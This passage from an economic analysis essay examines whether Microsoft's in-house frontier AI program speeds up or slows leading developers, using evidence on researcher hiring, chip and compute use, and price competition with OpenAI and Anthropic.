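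The CMA cleared the merger in September 2024 because Inflection put little pressure on its competitors. Pi had at most 5% of British visits to the chatbot sites in the sample, and rivals could easily have copied many of the features it was developing. The CMA examined competition in chatbots and models, so its decision doesn't show how the deal affected the market for researchers.

The price gives some idea of what Microsoft thought the team was worth. The waiver comes to about $470,000 per employee. The licence was also partly a payment for people, since Microsoft told the CMA it needed one so its new staff could use what they knew without risking a lawsuit. Together, the two payments come to about $9 million per employee. That money went to the company, which expected to pay its shareholders $380 million.

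No leading developer lost anyone in this deal. It strengthened Microsoft, while Inflection, a smaller developer, mostly dropped out of the race and turned to licensing its models to businesses. The CMA compared the deal with a world in which Inflection carried on as before. That comparison is probably generous to Inflection, which had trouble competing with the best models.

### Hires since 2025

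Microsoft then began hiring from Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Dyos (2025), in *Microsoft's AI boss just raided Google*, reported that it had hired Marco Tagliasacchi and Zalán Borsos, who had led work on a tool that turns text into a podcast. By July 2025 the Financial Times had counted at least 24 hires, according to Verdict, and Quartz cites a similar figure from a CNBC source. Fudzilla's *Microsoft raids Deepmind for AI talent* (2025) says that most, but not all, of the 24 came from DeepMind. Insiders said Suleyman called former colleagues himself and offered higher pay, smaller teams and less bureaucracy.

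These people weren't all researchers. The group included a software engineer and a product manager, and its best-known member, Amar Subramanya, had run engineering for Google's Gemini assistant. He joined Microsoft to work on Copilot and Bing. Microsoft would have needed people like that even if another company trained Copilot's underlying model, so it would probably have made most of these hires without a frontier program. It's unclear how many stayed with Copilot after Suleyman handed it over in March 2026.

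The superintelligence team itself provides better evidence of frontier hiring. When Microsoft announced the team in November 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that it already included several researchers from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. "Several" could mean very few from each, and Fortune didn't identify which of them had worked on their former employers' main models.

The largest group of newcomers reported in 2026 came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit research institute that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014. GeekWire identified at least 10 former Ai2 staff, including former chief executive Ali Farhadi, former chief operating officer Sophie Lebrecht, and the core of the group behind OLMo, a family of fully open language models. Some of them work on post-training, the stage where Microsoft seems to trail OpenAI most. Ai2's people also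 know how to build good models with little money. Suleyman praised Farhadi for releasing more than 100 models in one year, according to GeekWire's first report of the hires.

Microsoft has also lost John Langford, who led its AI Frontiers research group and left after the company moved the group into Microsoft AI. Mint's *Who is John Langford?* quotes his complaint about the division's leaders who came from Inflection: "The core philosophy there is scaling, and aggressively not research". He also said there was plenty of evidence that they didn't want his group. Microsoft has not replied publicly, and the group's web page says it still does frontier research. An anonymous commenter agreed with Langford, but one departure and one comment don't show that many researchers are leaving.

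### Microsoft's place in the market

Meta's offers are the best known. In 2025 it offered some OpenAI staff up to $100 million in signing bonuses and first-year pay, according to Windows Central. It also recruited more than a dozen top researchers from DeepMind and the data company Scale AI, according to a Business Insider article reposted by newscontroller (2026). The $100 million figure is a maximum, so it is weak evidence of what most researchers earn, and there are no comparable figures for Microsoft's offers.

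The most famous people who changed employers in 2026 went to companies other than Microsoft. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, joined Anthropic's pre-training team. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel prize for DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold, announced in June that he was also going to Anthropic. In August DeepMind lost its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, and three other senior figures in departures linked to a new start-up, according to Fortune (2026).

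Three current and two former DeepMind employees told Fortune that Meta and Microsoft were aggressively poaching staff with cash-heavy offers. They also attributed departures to low morale, frustration with Google's position in the race, and the appeal of shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies go public. Microsoft has been public for decades, so it can't offer pre-IPO shares, which may be one reason it competes with cash.

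On the known numbers, Microsoft was among the main recruiters from DeepMind in 2025 and a less prominent one in 2026. Turning those numbers into a share of all hiring would be misleading, because Microsoft's 24 include product staff, Meta's dozen were all described as top researchers, and nobody has a full list of moves. Some of the movement may also cancel out. CryptoRank reports that Google said DeepMind loses staff more slowly than the industry average and had hired a comparable number from its rivals.

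### What one hire changes

How a Microsoft hire affects the leading developers depends on what the researcher would have done otherwise. To give a sense of scale with invented numbers, suppose a leading developer has 1,000 researchers and Microsoft has 200. Suppose also that a developer's speed rises with the square root of its research staff, so doubling the staff makes it about 1.4 times as fast.

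If the researcher would otherwise have stayed with the leader, the leader's speed falls by 0.05%, and it loses about four hours of progress over a year. Microsoft's speed rises by 0.25%, a gain of nearly a day. The gap narrows mainly because Microsoft speeds up. If all 24 of the 2025 hires had been researchers at one such leader, it would have lost a little over four days a year. Losing one star researcher as productive as 50 ordinary ones would set it back about nine days.

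The leader can also replace the person, perhaps by hiring from another follower, which then loses a researcher. Keeping its other researchers may cost the leader more than hiring a replacement. If it gives 50 similar researchers an extra $1 million a year each so that they don't leave too, it spends $50 million a year because of one departure.

Contracts delay the benefit to the new employer. Windows Central describes strict non-compete clauses at DeepMind and paid leave that can last a year. Jumper has a year of this "garden leave", during which a departing employee is paid not to work for a competitor. The leader loses the researcher immediately, so the frontier as a whole has one researcher fewer for that year. Meanwhile, the researcher's knowledge of the old employer's methods goes out of date.

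If the researcher would otherwise have joined another follower, such as Meta, the leaders lose nobody. A follower as small as Microsoft misses out on the day of progress that Microsoft gains. But pay can still rise, because it usually settles just above the second-highest offer. Suppose a researcher is worth $10 million a year to Meta, $6 million to another developer and $4 million to Microsoft. Meta can hire them for a little over $6 million, with or without Microsoft's interest. If Microsoft were willing to offer $8 million, Meta would have to pay about $8 million, even though Microsoft hired nobody.

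Microsoft therefore probably affects the pay of experienced engineers more than that of the most famous researchers, to whom Meta made extraordinary offers. The leading developers also have to match the engineers' higher salaries, but the extra cost is unlikely to slow them much unless they are short of money.

The last possibility is that the researcher would otherwise have left frontier work, and the Ai2 group comes closest to that. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, said it was very hard to do extreme-scale model work inside a nonprofit, and Ai2's main funder had replaced a general annual budget with funding for individual proposals. The Decoder's *Microsoft hires top AI researchers from Allen Institute for AI* presents the hires as a major loss for the institute. If these researchers would have moved to smaller academic projects, Microsoft has added people to the frontier without slowing any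 leading developer. The effect on pay is also small, because the supply of frontier researchers grows along with the demand.

Still, people who had built OLMo and wanted to keep training large models could presumably have found jobs at OpenAI or Google. In that case, Microsoft kept a leading developer from gaining a researcher, which sets that developer back about as much as losing one. Nobody has published what other offers these people had.

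About a quarter of Microsoft's identified hires came from DeepMind, and many of those went to work on Copilot. The unnamed researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic could matter disproportionately, but overall the program has probably delayed the leading developers by days rather than months.

### Whether hiring only moves people around

Over a single year, hiring mostly moves people between developers. Few people have run a large pre-training job, and higher pay can't immediately produce more of them. The argument is weaker over several years, because high salaries attract people from other fields and each new program trains some of its own. A junior engineer who worked on MAI-Base-2 has experience that only a few employers could have provided, and can take it to any of the others.

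Researchers also bring methods with them when they change employers. Microsoft refuses to train its models on rivals' outputs, but its team includes researchers who developed their skills at five competing organisations. They can't legally bring confidential documents, but they know which approaches failed. The CMA noted that AI know-how goes out of date quickly unless a team keeps developing it, which makes people who have recently worked at a leader especially valuable. This spread of know-how helps followers more than leaders. The evidence for it at Microsoft is indirect, since no outsider can trace a feature of an MAI model to a particular hire.

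Some of Microsoft's hiring may reduce the spread of knowledge. Ai2 publishes the weights, training data and code of its models, so any student can see how a language model is made. Microsoft keeps most of that private. The damage is limited for now, because Farhadi, Hanna Hajishirzi and Ranjay Krishna are keeping their university posts, and Ai2 still has a $152 million open-model project. But ten experienced people are a lot for a small institute to replace. If Langford's complaint that Microsoft's program scales known methods is fair, the program also trains people to do that and produces fewer ideas for others to use.

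Microsoft's hiring therefore does more than move researchers between developers, and its other effects mostly help developers behind the leaders. It somewhat raises pay and the number of people who can train large models, but doesn't take enough researchers from the leaders to slow them noticeably.

### Researchers and AI agents

AI agents now do some of the programming and testing that human researchers used to do, so a developer may need fewer people than it did in 2025. That doesn't necessarily make each person less important. Suppose agents instantly do half of every researcher's work. Each researcher then gets twice as much done, but a leading developer that loses one of its 1,000 researchers still loses 0.05% of its speed, the same as it would without agents, because the other half of the work still needs a human.

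Headcount becomes a weaker limit if agents can do the whole job, or if something else, most likely compute, runs out first. Researchers who work twice as fast can propose twice as many experiments, but if there aren't enough chips to run them all, gaining or losing one researcher makes little difference. Suleyman's claim that intelligence is "a function of compute" fits this view.

Companies were still bidding hard for senior researchers in the summer of 2026, when AI agents were far better than a year earlier, which suggests that they consider some people very hard to replace. This makes sense if agents are good at carrying out experiments and the scarce skill is choosing which ones to run on limited chips. In that case, the number of ordinary researchers probably limits developers less than it did in 2025, while the few people who decide what to train matter at least as much as before.

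## Does it take computing power from rivals or add to the total?

Microsoft's supply of chips is limited too, and a chip can't do anything else while it trains an MAI model. Over a few months, Microsoft's program fits Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' assumption of a fixed pool of compute better than Gan's assumption that each new lab brings its own. Gan's assumption becomes more reasonable over several years. Either way, the size of the effect depends on how many chips the program uses, and for now it uses few by Microsoft's standards.

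### How much compute the training runs used

Microsoft trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 H100 chips, MAI-Base-1 on 8,192 GB200s and MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200s. These counts aren't directly comparable because the GB200 is much faster. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports the speed of both chips when training DeepSeek-V3, a model with the same general design as Microsoft's. Each H100 performed 368 trillion useful operations a second, and each GB200 performed 1,048 trillion. At those speeds, 15,000 H100s are equivalent to about 5,300 GB200s, so the cluster that trained MAI-Base-2 was roughly three times as fast as the one that trained MAI-1-preview.

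Microsoft's training runs are still small next to the largest ones. Albergotti (2025) reported in *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models* that xAI had trained its Grok model on more than 100,000 H100s, which are equivalent in computing power to about 35,000 GB200s. So in 2025 xAI already had a cluster more than twice as fast as the one Microsoft used for MAI-Base-2 about a year later. This is only one comparison, because leading developers rarely disclose their compute, but the largest runs of late 2026 are probably bigger still.

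The total compute of the MAI-Base-2 run is the number of chips times the top speed of each chip, the length of the run in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of the top speed that goes into useful work. A GB200 can do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, and 38 days is 3.28 million seconds. At 35% utilisation, this gives:

16,000 × 2.5 × 10^15 × 3.28 million × 0.35 ≈ 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP

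The utilisation figure is the least well supported number here. Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2* gives 35%, up from 24%, but only for the mixture-of-experts layers. *MAI-Thinking-1* reports 18% to 22% for MAI-Base-1 in early set-ups. At 22%, the estimate for the new run would fall to 2.9 × 10^25, and at the equivalent of 42% reached in the Megatron test, it would rise to 5.5 × 10^25.

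The "16,000" figure is much more likely to count single graphics processors (GPUs) than modules, although "GB200" can mean a module that holds two GPUs. Microsoft's Azure engineers describe 128 racks of GB200s as 8,192 GPUs, or 64 to a rack, and both Exame and Le Monde Informatique write "16,000 GPUs". If Microsoft had counted modules, the total would double to about 10^26.

Another way to estimate the compute is from the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. MAI-Base-1 had 35 billion active parameters and learned from 30 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. *MAI-Thinking-1* reports that interruptions and slowdowns took up 51 hours and that 90% of the run was productive, so the run must have lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. At 22% utilisation,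 the chips would have done 7.4 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, so the two methods agree fairly well.

If MAI-Base-2 used 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, it would have trained on about 96 trillion tokens, more than three times as many as MAI-Base-1. That is possible but a lot of text, so the true figure may be closer to 3 × 10^25 FLOP. MAI-Base-2 therefore probably used four to seven times as much compute as MAI-Base-1.

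Better methods have let Microsoft use fewer chips than it otherwise would have. Le Monde Informatique reports Microsoft's claim that MAI-Base-2 is 6.3 to 12.7 times as compute-efficient as MAI-Base-1. If that is right, a model as good as MAI-Base-2 would have taken roughly 3 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP with the old methods. Microsoft says it used part of the gain to train a larger model, so the gain reduced its demand for chips less than it could have.

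### What the same chips could have earned

The MAI-Base-2 run took 14.6 million chip-hours. Cloud prices for a GB200 vary with the size and length of the contract, but if Microsoft could have charged $5 an hour, it gave up $73 million in rent. Azure earned $33.2 billion between July and September, according to ChannelNews' *Microsoft : Azure bondit de 48 %*, and most or all of the run took place in that quarter. The lost rent was therefore about 0.2% of Azure's earnings for the quarter, and would have reached 1% only at a price of $23 an hour.

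Comparing power use gives a similar answer without assuming any prices. Inc. Russia, a business site, reports that a rack of 72 GB300s, the successor to the GB200, draws 142 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the 16,000 chips in the MAI-Base-2 cluster need about 32 megawatts, not counting most of the cooling. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the two quarters it described to investors, so the cluster uses about 3% of what Microsoft adds in a quarter. Microsoft expects to double its total capacity in two years. At a gigawatt a quarter, that would mean growing from about 8 gigawatts to 16, and the cluster would use between 0.2% and 0.4% of the total.

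But developers need chips for experiments, failed runs and post-training as well as the final pre-training run, and Microsoft doesn't publish a total for MAI. If MAI kept a cluster of 16,000 GB200s busy all year, it would use 140 million chip-hours, nearly ten times as many as the MAI-Base-2 run. At $5 an hour, that would cost $700 million, or about 0.7% of Azure's revenue, which passed $100 billion in the year to June 2026. Three such clusters would cost about 2%.

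### Who gets Microsoft's chips

On Microsoft's January 2026 earnings call, an analyst asked why Azure wasn't growing faster when Microsoft was spending so much (Microsoft, 2026). Amy Hood, the finance chief, said new GPUs go first to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitHub Copilot, then to research and product development, and Azure's customers get "the remainder". She said Azure's growth would have been over 40%, rather than the reported 39%, if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online between July and December 2025.

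Judging by its later growth, Azure's revenue was a little over $70 billion in the previous fiscal year, so one percentage point of growth is worth roughly $180 million a quarter. By coincidence, 16,000 GB200s would earn about the same amount in a quarter at $5 an hour. "Over 40" could mean a few points more, and the gap includes the chips that went to Copilot, so we can't calculate MAI's share. But the gap wasn't very large, even though a finance chief who wanted to reassure investors about Azure had a strong incentive to make it sound large.

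Microsoft did this deliberately. In October 2025, CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quoted Nadella on why Microsoft turned some business away: "We have to fund our own R&D and model capability." As a result, shareholders had to accept slower Azure growth, at least for a while.

The shortage has lasted longer than Microsoft expected. *Microsoft Q1 FY'26 earnings* (Foley, 2025) reported that executives expected no relief until after June 2026. On a call at the end of July (Microsoft, 2026), Hood said that demand exceeded supply "in a relatively extreme moment". She also said that when Microsoft got more capacity out of its existing chips, it sold that capacity within the quarter. So Microsoft could almost certainly have sold the capacity of MAI's chips to customers.

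OpenAI is very likely one of those buyers, since it has committed to $250 billion of additional Azure services. Hood said in January that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of signed business, or about $280 billion. The MAI-Base-2 run, at $73 million, is tiny by comparison. OpenAI can now buy from any cloud, though Exame (2026) describes Microsoft as still its main cloud partner.

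OpenAI probably keeps its chips when Microsoft gives some to MAI. Hood said that for its largest GPU contracts, Microsoft has already sold the chips for their entire useful life. Microsoft can't easily take those chips back for its own training without breaking a contract. Giving chips to MAI instead leaves fewer for customers without that protection, such as a company that wants to rent GPUs at short notice or a growing start-up. Some of those customers use the chips to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, so the leaders may lose a little revenue, but they keep the clusters they train on.

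In the worst case for the leaders, frontier developers would have rented every chip-hour that MAI used. Microsoft's cloud revenue for the year to June was $214 billion, and just over 10% of it, or somewhat more than $21 billion, came from frontier model companies. Renting MAI's cluster all year would have given them about 3% more computing power from Microsoft, and a smaller percentage increase in their total, since they also buy from other clouds.

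MAI models also free some chips. Nadella said in July that MAI-Voice-2-Flash had cut GPU costs by 89% in Dynamics 365, Microsoft's business software, and that MAI-Image-2.5 had cut them by up to 84% in PowerPoint. With an 84% saving, a job that used 19,000 chips would free about 16,000 of them, enough to replace the training cluster. Microsoft hasn't said how many chips either job uses, and image and voice features are probably a small part of its load. Only part of the savings should count in MAI's favor, because Microsoft could have built small models without a frontier program and cheaper features tend to attract more use.

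### The short run and the long run

Whether MAI's demand takes chips from others or brings new ones into existence depends on how fast supply can respond. Economists describe this with two numbers. Let σ be the percentage by which suppliers increase output when the price rises by 1%, and δ the percentage by which other buyers cut their purchases. When a new buyer arrives, the price rises until extra output and other buyers' cuts together cover the new demand. The share that comes from other buyers is:

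share taken from others = δ / (σ + δ)

Suppose other buyers cut purchases by 1% when the price rises by 1%. In a shortage, the same price rise may increase output by only 0.2%, and then 83% of MAI's chips would otherwise have gone to other buyers. After several years, when factories and power plants have had time to expand, output might rise by 3%, and the share would fall to 25%. These values are invented, but the share does fall as supply has more time to expand. For a cluster that provides 140 million chip-hours a year, other buyers would lose about 117 million in the first case and 35 million in the second.

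Within Microsoft, the short-run tradeoff between MAI and Azure is even stricter than the formula suggests. If Microsoft already buys every chip it can get and supply with power, dropping the MAI program wouldn't change its purchases, and Azure would gain every chip that MAI lost. Microsoft's October results point to limits other than money. According to ChannelNews, it invested $45.2 billion in the quarter, against the $50 billion expected, and still had $18.6 billion of free cash flow. With cash to spare and customers waiting, Microsoft was probably short of equipment or of places with power to run it. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports that about three quarters of the spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, and that higher memory and storage prices accounted for part of the spending.

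Hood's comments in July are the best evidence for the long-run argument. When an analyst asked what would happen if the industry built too much, she replied that most of the spending goes on processors with fairly short lead times, and that if demand changes "you just slow down". This implies that Microsoft's orders follow demand once there is enough supply. In that case, Microsoft would order fewer chips without the MAI program, and its suppliers would have less reason to expand.

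But the extra supply is unlikely to match MAI's demand fully. Microsoft's executives worry about overbuilding. Nadella told the same analyst that they were all reading about 1873, the year a railway boom ended in a financial crash. Chipmakers also build factories for the whole market, and MAI's orders are a small part of Microsoft's and an even smaller part of Nvidia's. And chips that arrive in 2029 don't help a rival who needed them in 2026. For the next year or two, most of the compute MAI uses would otherwise have gone to somebody else.

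### Maia, Microsoft's own chip

Microsoft also designs its own AI chips, called Maia, but so far they only partly give MAI a supply of computing power that rivals don't compete for. *Maia 200* (2026) describes the current chip as mainly optimised for inference, or running a finished model to serve users. Large pre-training runs still use Nvidia's chips. In January Nadella said Microsoft would first use Maia 200 for inference and for generating artificial training data for the superintelligence team. By July the chip was running both OpenAI's and Microsoft's models.

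An inference chip can still help with training, because a model runs inference when it generates attempts during reinforcement learning. Moving that work to Maia frees Nvidia chips for pre-training or for paying customers.

In October Microsoft announced the next version, Maia 300, which it will begin to install in 2027. ETV Bharat's *Microsoft Announces Next-Generation Custom AI Chip Maia 300* (2026) lists inference and data generation for the MAI team among the chip's uses, along with GitHub, Foundry and Dragon Copilot, an assistant for doctors. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Unveils Maia 300 AI Chip* relays a Reuters report that Microsoft was negotiating with TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, for more than 300,000 of the chips in 2027 and eventually aimed for more than a million. A Microsoft manager replied that the figures didn't reflect the scale of the program.

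The power figures suggest he meant that they were too low. A rack holds 96 chips and draws 167 kilowatts, so 300,000 chips would need about 520 megawatts. Microsoft has promised deployments of several gigawatts. Two gigawatts would power about 1.15 million chips, though Microsoft's figure may also include the older Maia 200 or the rest of the data centre.

If Microsoft installs even 300,000 Maia chips, they will draw about 16 times as much power as the MAI-Base-2 cluster. That would add a lot to Microsoft's capacity, but most of it shouldn't be credited to the MAI program, because Microsoft also runs GPT models on Maia and would want a cheaper way to do that even if it trained no models itself. The chips also wouldn't be purely an addition to the industry's total, because they use TSMC's most advanced manufacturing and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory each, and other chip designers want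 both. Some of the chips may go to a rival, since Free Press Journal reports that Microsoft has discussed supplying them to Anthropic, though there is no final deal.

### How large a run would matter

MAI's share of Microsoft's chips will probably grow. Suleyman told Albergotti in 2025 that Microsoft had "an enormous five year roadmap", and he has since called for gigawatt-scale computing. Microsoft has linked its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta into a single system suited to very large training runs. It hasn't said how much of that system MAI will get.

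This is what larger runs would take if they used GB200s for 38 days, as MAI-Base-2 did, again at $5 per chip-hour:

| Size compared with MAI-Base-2 | Compute (FLOP) | Chips | Power | Lost rent | Share of a quarter's Azure revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 10^25 | 16,000 | 32 MW | $73 million | 0.2% |
| 10 | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 | 320 MW | $730 million | 2% |
| 35 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 560,000 | 1.1 GW | $2.6 billion | 8% |
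| 100 | 5 × 10^27 | 1.6 million | 3.2 GW | $7.3 billion | 22% |

Newer chips do more work for the same power, so a real run in 2027 would need fewer chips and fewer megawatts than the table shows. Microsoft could also spread a run over several months, which would lower the power it needs at any one time but not the total chip-hours.

Assuming it uses one cluster, today's program takes less than 1% of Azure's capacity, and very little of that from the companies at the frontier. A run ten times the size would be manageable, but it would use about a third of the power Microsoft adds in a quarter, and unprotected Azure customers would notice. A run around 35 times the size would need as much power as Microsoft adds in a quarter. Microsoft would then have to choose between its own model and new contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the shortage could delay one of their training runs.

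Thirty-five is also roughly the yearly increase in compute that Microsoft would need to catch up with OpenAI by the end of 2027, if it starts seven months behind and finds no better methods than OpenAI's. So the program takes little compute from rivals while Microsoft is content to follow, but could take a great deal if Microsoft tries to catch up mainly by spending more.

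## Do the leading developers move faster because Microsoft competes?

Microsoft takes too few researchers and chips from the leading developers to change their pace, but it may take customers from them. It sells software to most large companies and chooses which models run in that software. When it chooses its own, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are used less, and those companies might respond by releasing better models sooner.

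### What Microsoft has moved to its own models

According to The Star (*Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps*, 2026), MAI models were handling tens of thousands of Excel and Outlook prompts a week in early July 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic models used to do more of that work. Wheatley (*Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, 2026) reports that Copilot handles many millions of prompts a week. If that means at least ten million, MAI's share was 1% or less. Stan (*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*, 2026) reports that Microsoft moved tasks where its own models were cheaper or where rules about where customers' data is kept favoured them.

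MAI's share has probably grown since then. In November Microsoft introduced MAI Work Flash, a small model for Excel, Word, PowerPoint and Teams. But MAI still competes mainly for easier work. On 1 December Judson Althoff, who runs Microsoft's commercial business, said that Copilot selects a model automatically for everyday requests, and that customers with harder work can switch to an OpenAI or Anthropic model and pay by use, according to MarketBeat's *Microsoft’s Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*.

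Microsoft also took sales from Anthropic by cutting off Claude Code for some of its own staff. Thousands of employees had gained access only in December 2025, but by May Microsoft was cancelling most of the licences in the division that makes Windows, Outlook and Teams. It told developers there to switch to GitHub's command-line tool by the end of June. The Decoder's *Microsoft pulls Claude Code licenses and pushes developers back* gives consolidation as the official reason, but its sources also pointed to savings before the end of Microsoft's financial year. Some of the money probably still reached Anthropic, because GitHub Copilot pays Anthropic for the Claude models it offers.

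Anthropic has the most to lose because Microsoft pays for what it uses. Holmes, Muppidi and Perloff reported in *Microsoft’s Spending on Anthropic AI Is on Pace to Hit $500 Million* that Microsoft was on course to spend nearly $500 million in a year on Anthropic's models for its products. Suleyman said in June that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate" the cost, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI chief says the company wants to “eliminate” what it pays* (2026).

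Here are some rough upper estimates of the sales at stake for Anthropic:

| What Microsoft moves away from Anthropic | Sales at stake per year | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Excel and Outlook prompts, as of July | $5 million | 100,000 prompts a week, all from Anthropic, at $1 each |
| Claude Code licences | $90 million | 5,000 developers at $1,500 a month |
| All Anthropic models in Microsoft's products | $500 million | the reported pace of spending |

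The $1,500 is a high figure for an average developer, because it's the monthly limit per employee for each AI tool that Uber set after using up its annual budget in four months. Even the full $500 million was only about 3.5% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which the company put at $14 billion in February 2026. Anthropic was growing quickly, so the share has probably shrunk.

Microsoft is also helping Anthropic sell, even as its own model team tries to cut Anthropic's income. The Decoder's *Despite OpenAI partnership, Microsoft is one of Anthropic's biggest customers* reports that Microsoft lets its Azure sales staff count sales of Anthropic's models towards their quotas, which is unusual for another company's product, and that Microsoft has invested up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

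OpenAI loses much less when Microsoft switches models. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* reports that the partnership lets Microsoft use OpenAI's models at no extra cost, while The Star describes a discount. The revenue share that Microsoft stopped paying in April covered OpenAI products that Microsoft resold on its cloud, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI may therefore lose no money when an MAI model answers an Excel question instead of a GPT model.

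Microsoft has a reason to hold back when it competes with OpenAI for a customer. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to Ars Technica, so Microsoft loses 20 cents for every dollar that a customer moves from ChatGPT to Copilot. That loss ends when the payments reach their cap, perhaps fairly soon. HotHardware reported a cap of $38 billion, and The Daily Upside's *Microsoft Remains the Adult in the AI Room* puts Microsoft's receipts from the agreement at $10 billion for July to September 2026. The $10 billion probably includes something else, because a 20% share alone would mean OpenAI had sold $50 billion in three months, more than half of what Microsoft sold. But even if only half of it counts, payments at that pace would reach the cap in under two years.

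Microsoft is also unlikely to stop buying other developers' models altogether. Meta trains its own frontier models and still spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on models through Azure, according to The Next Web's *Meta pays Microsoft hundreds of millions a year to rent AI models*.

### What Microsoft charges

Until June 2026, GitHub Copilot could charge the same for a quick question as for hours of autonomous programming, and GitHub absorbed much of the difference in cost. Copilot now bills by the token, at the rates that model developers charge GitHub, according to Hindustan Times' *GitHub Copilot’s new pricing could raise costs 9x from June 1* (2026). The newspaper expected its own bill to rise about ninefold. Customers who once had little reason to care which model they used can now save money by choosing a cheaper one.

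In August Microsoft released a cheaper coding model, MAI Code 1.1 Flash. It costs $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, down from $0.75 and $4.50 for the earlier version, according to 24 Kanal's *Microsoft выпустила собственную модель для написания кода* (2026). Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash* (2026) claims that the model needs 25% fewer tokens per task, which would cut the cost of a task to about a fifth of what it was. Since October, customers have been able to download the model and run it on their own computers without usage fees, although Microsoft recommends more than 120 gigabytes of memory.

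Microsoft's November claim that MAI Code 2 costs 40% as much as GPT-6.1 Sol and 5% as much as Claude Opus 5.5 relies on a promotional 50% discount, according to Exame's *Microsoft lança IA própria para programar e disputa preço com OpenAI* (2026). At full price, the model would cost about 80% as much as Sol and 10% as much as Opus. The performance figures are averages over four tests, three of which Microsoft ran on its own platform. Microsoft also says it didn't tune the model for very long autonomous jobs.

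Once the discount ends, someone who already uses Sol would save about a fifth by switching. That saving is useful, but it probably wouldn't make OpenAI change its plans.

The biggest savings Microsoft claims come from customers who tune a small model for one job. In Microsoft AI's *Microsoft Frontier Tuning*, AT&T reports that its version of MAI Code 2 Flash beats Sol at routine analysis of its 5G network and costs a fiftieth as much. For every dollar AT&T stops paying for Sol, Microsoft would collect two cents and AT&T would keep the rest. Competition like this shrinks AI developers' total revenue unless customers use far more AI in response.

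### Why losing sales could push either way

A developer that loses sales has more reason to improve its models, but less money to do it with. Suppose Anthropic lost all $500 million of Microsoft's business and half of that was profit. It would have $250 million a year less to spend, which is about the cost of renting chips for three training runs the size of MAI-Base-2's. But The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could exceed $1 trillion. At $1 trillion, it could replace the lost profit by selling an extra 0.025% of the company each year.

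The loss of one customer therefore won't slow Anthropic much. A general price war would be more serious, and Microsoft could afford one for longer than some of its rivals. Martin (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s profit jumps 32% despite big increase in spending* that Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $9.1 billion more than it took in between July and September, and that Meta's cash flow was also negative, while Microsoft's was still positive.

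Economists have long debated whether competition speeds up innovation. In *Competition and Innovation*, Aghion, Bloom, Blundell and colleagues (2005) compared the patents of British listed companies between 1973 and 1994 with how competitive their industries were. They found that innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

Their explanation turns on how far apart the firms are. Take an industry with two firms. If one is a step ahead, it earns a profit of P and the other earns nothing. If they are level, each earns (1 − D) × P, where D measures how hard they compete. D is 0.5 if they share the profit peacefully and 1 if competition wipes it out. A firm's incentive to innovate is the profit it would gain:

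gain from pulling ahead of an equal = P − (1 − D) × P = D × P

gain from catching up with a leader = (1 − D) × P

If P is $10 billion and D is 0.5, both gains are $5 billion. If D rises to 0.9, pulling ahead is worth $9 billion and catching up only $1 billion. So fiercer competition makes evenly matched firms work harder but discourages firms that are behind.

OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly level, so anything that reduces what they earn while neither leads should make each more eager to pull ahead. Microsoft reduces those earnings only for routine work, where its models are good enough to be an alternative. That gives OpenAI and Anthropic a reason to put more effort into the difficult tasks that Microsoft's models can't yet do.

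The formula implies that if OpenAI and Anthropic already compete hard, Microsoft would make little profit by becoming the third company at their level. But the formula leaves out what Microsoft would save by buying less from its suppliers, which is a large part of its motive.

*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell, Griffith and colleagues, 2009) found that the threat of technologically advanced foreign firms entering British industries encouraged innovation in industries close to the world's best and discouraged it in those far behind. OpenAI and Anthropic are at the frontier, so this counts in favour of Microsoft speeding them up. But the newcomers in the study were advanced firms, and Microsoft's general models are still five to nine months behind.

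The gap between leader and follower matters more in models of patent races. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and colleagues, 1983) showed that a firm can sometimes drop out as soon as it falls slightly behind, because it knows the leader can match any extra effort. The leader can then relax. The race stays close only if the follower has some way to jump ahead.

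In *Racing with Uncertainty*, Harris and Vickers (1987) added luck to the race, so a follower always has some chance. The leader generally works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. To see why, suppose that winning is worth $100 billion and hurrying costs the leader $2 billion. These are invented numbers:

- A follower two months behind has a 30% chance of winning if the leader doesn't hurry and 20% if it does. Hurrying is worth $10 billion to the leader, so it hurries.
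- A follower eight months behind has a 4% chance if the leader doesn't hurry and 3% if it does. Hurrying is worth $1 billion, so the leader keeps its normal pace.

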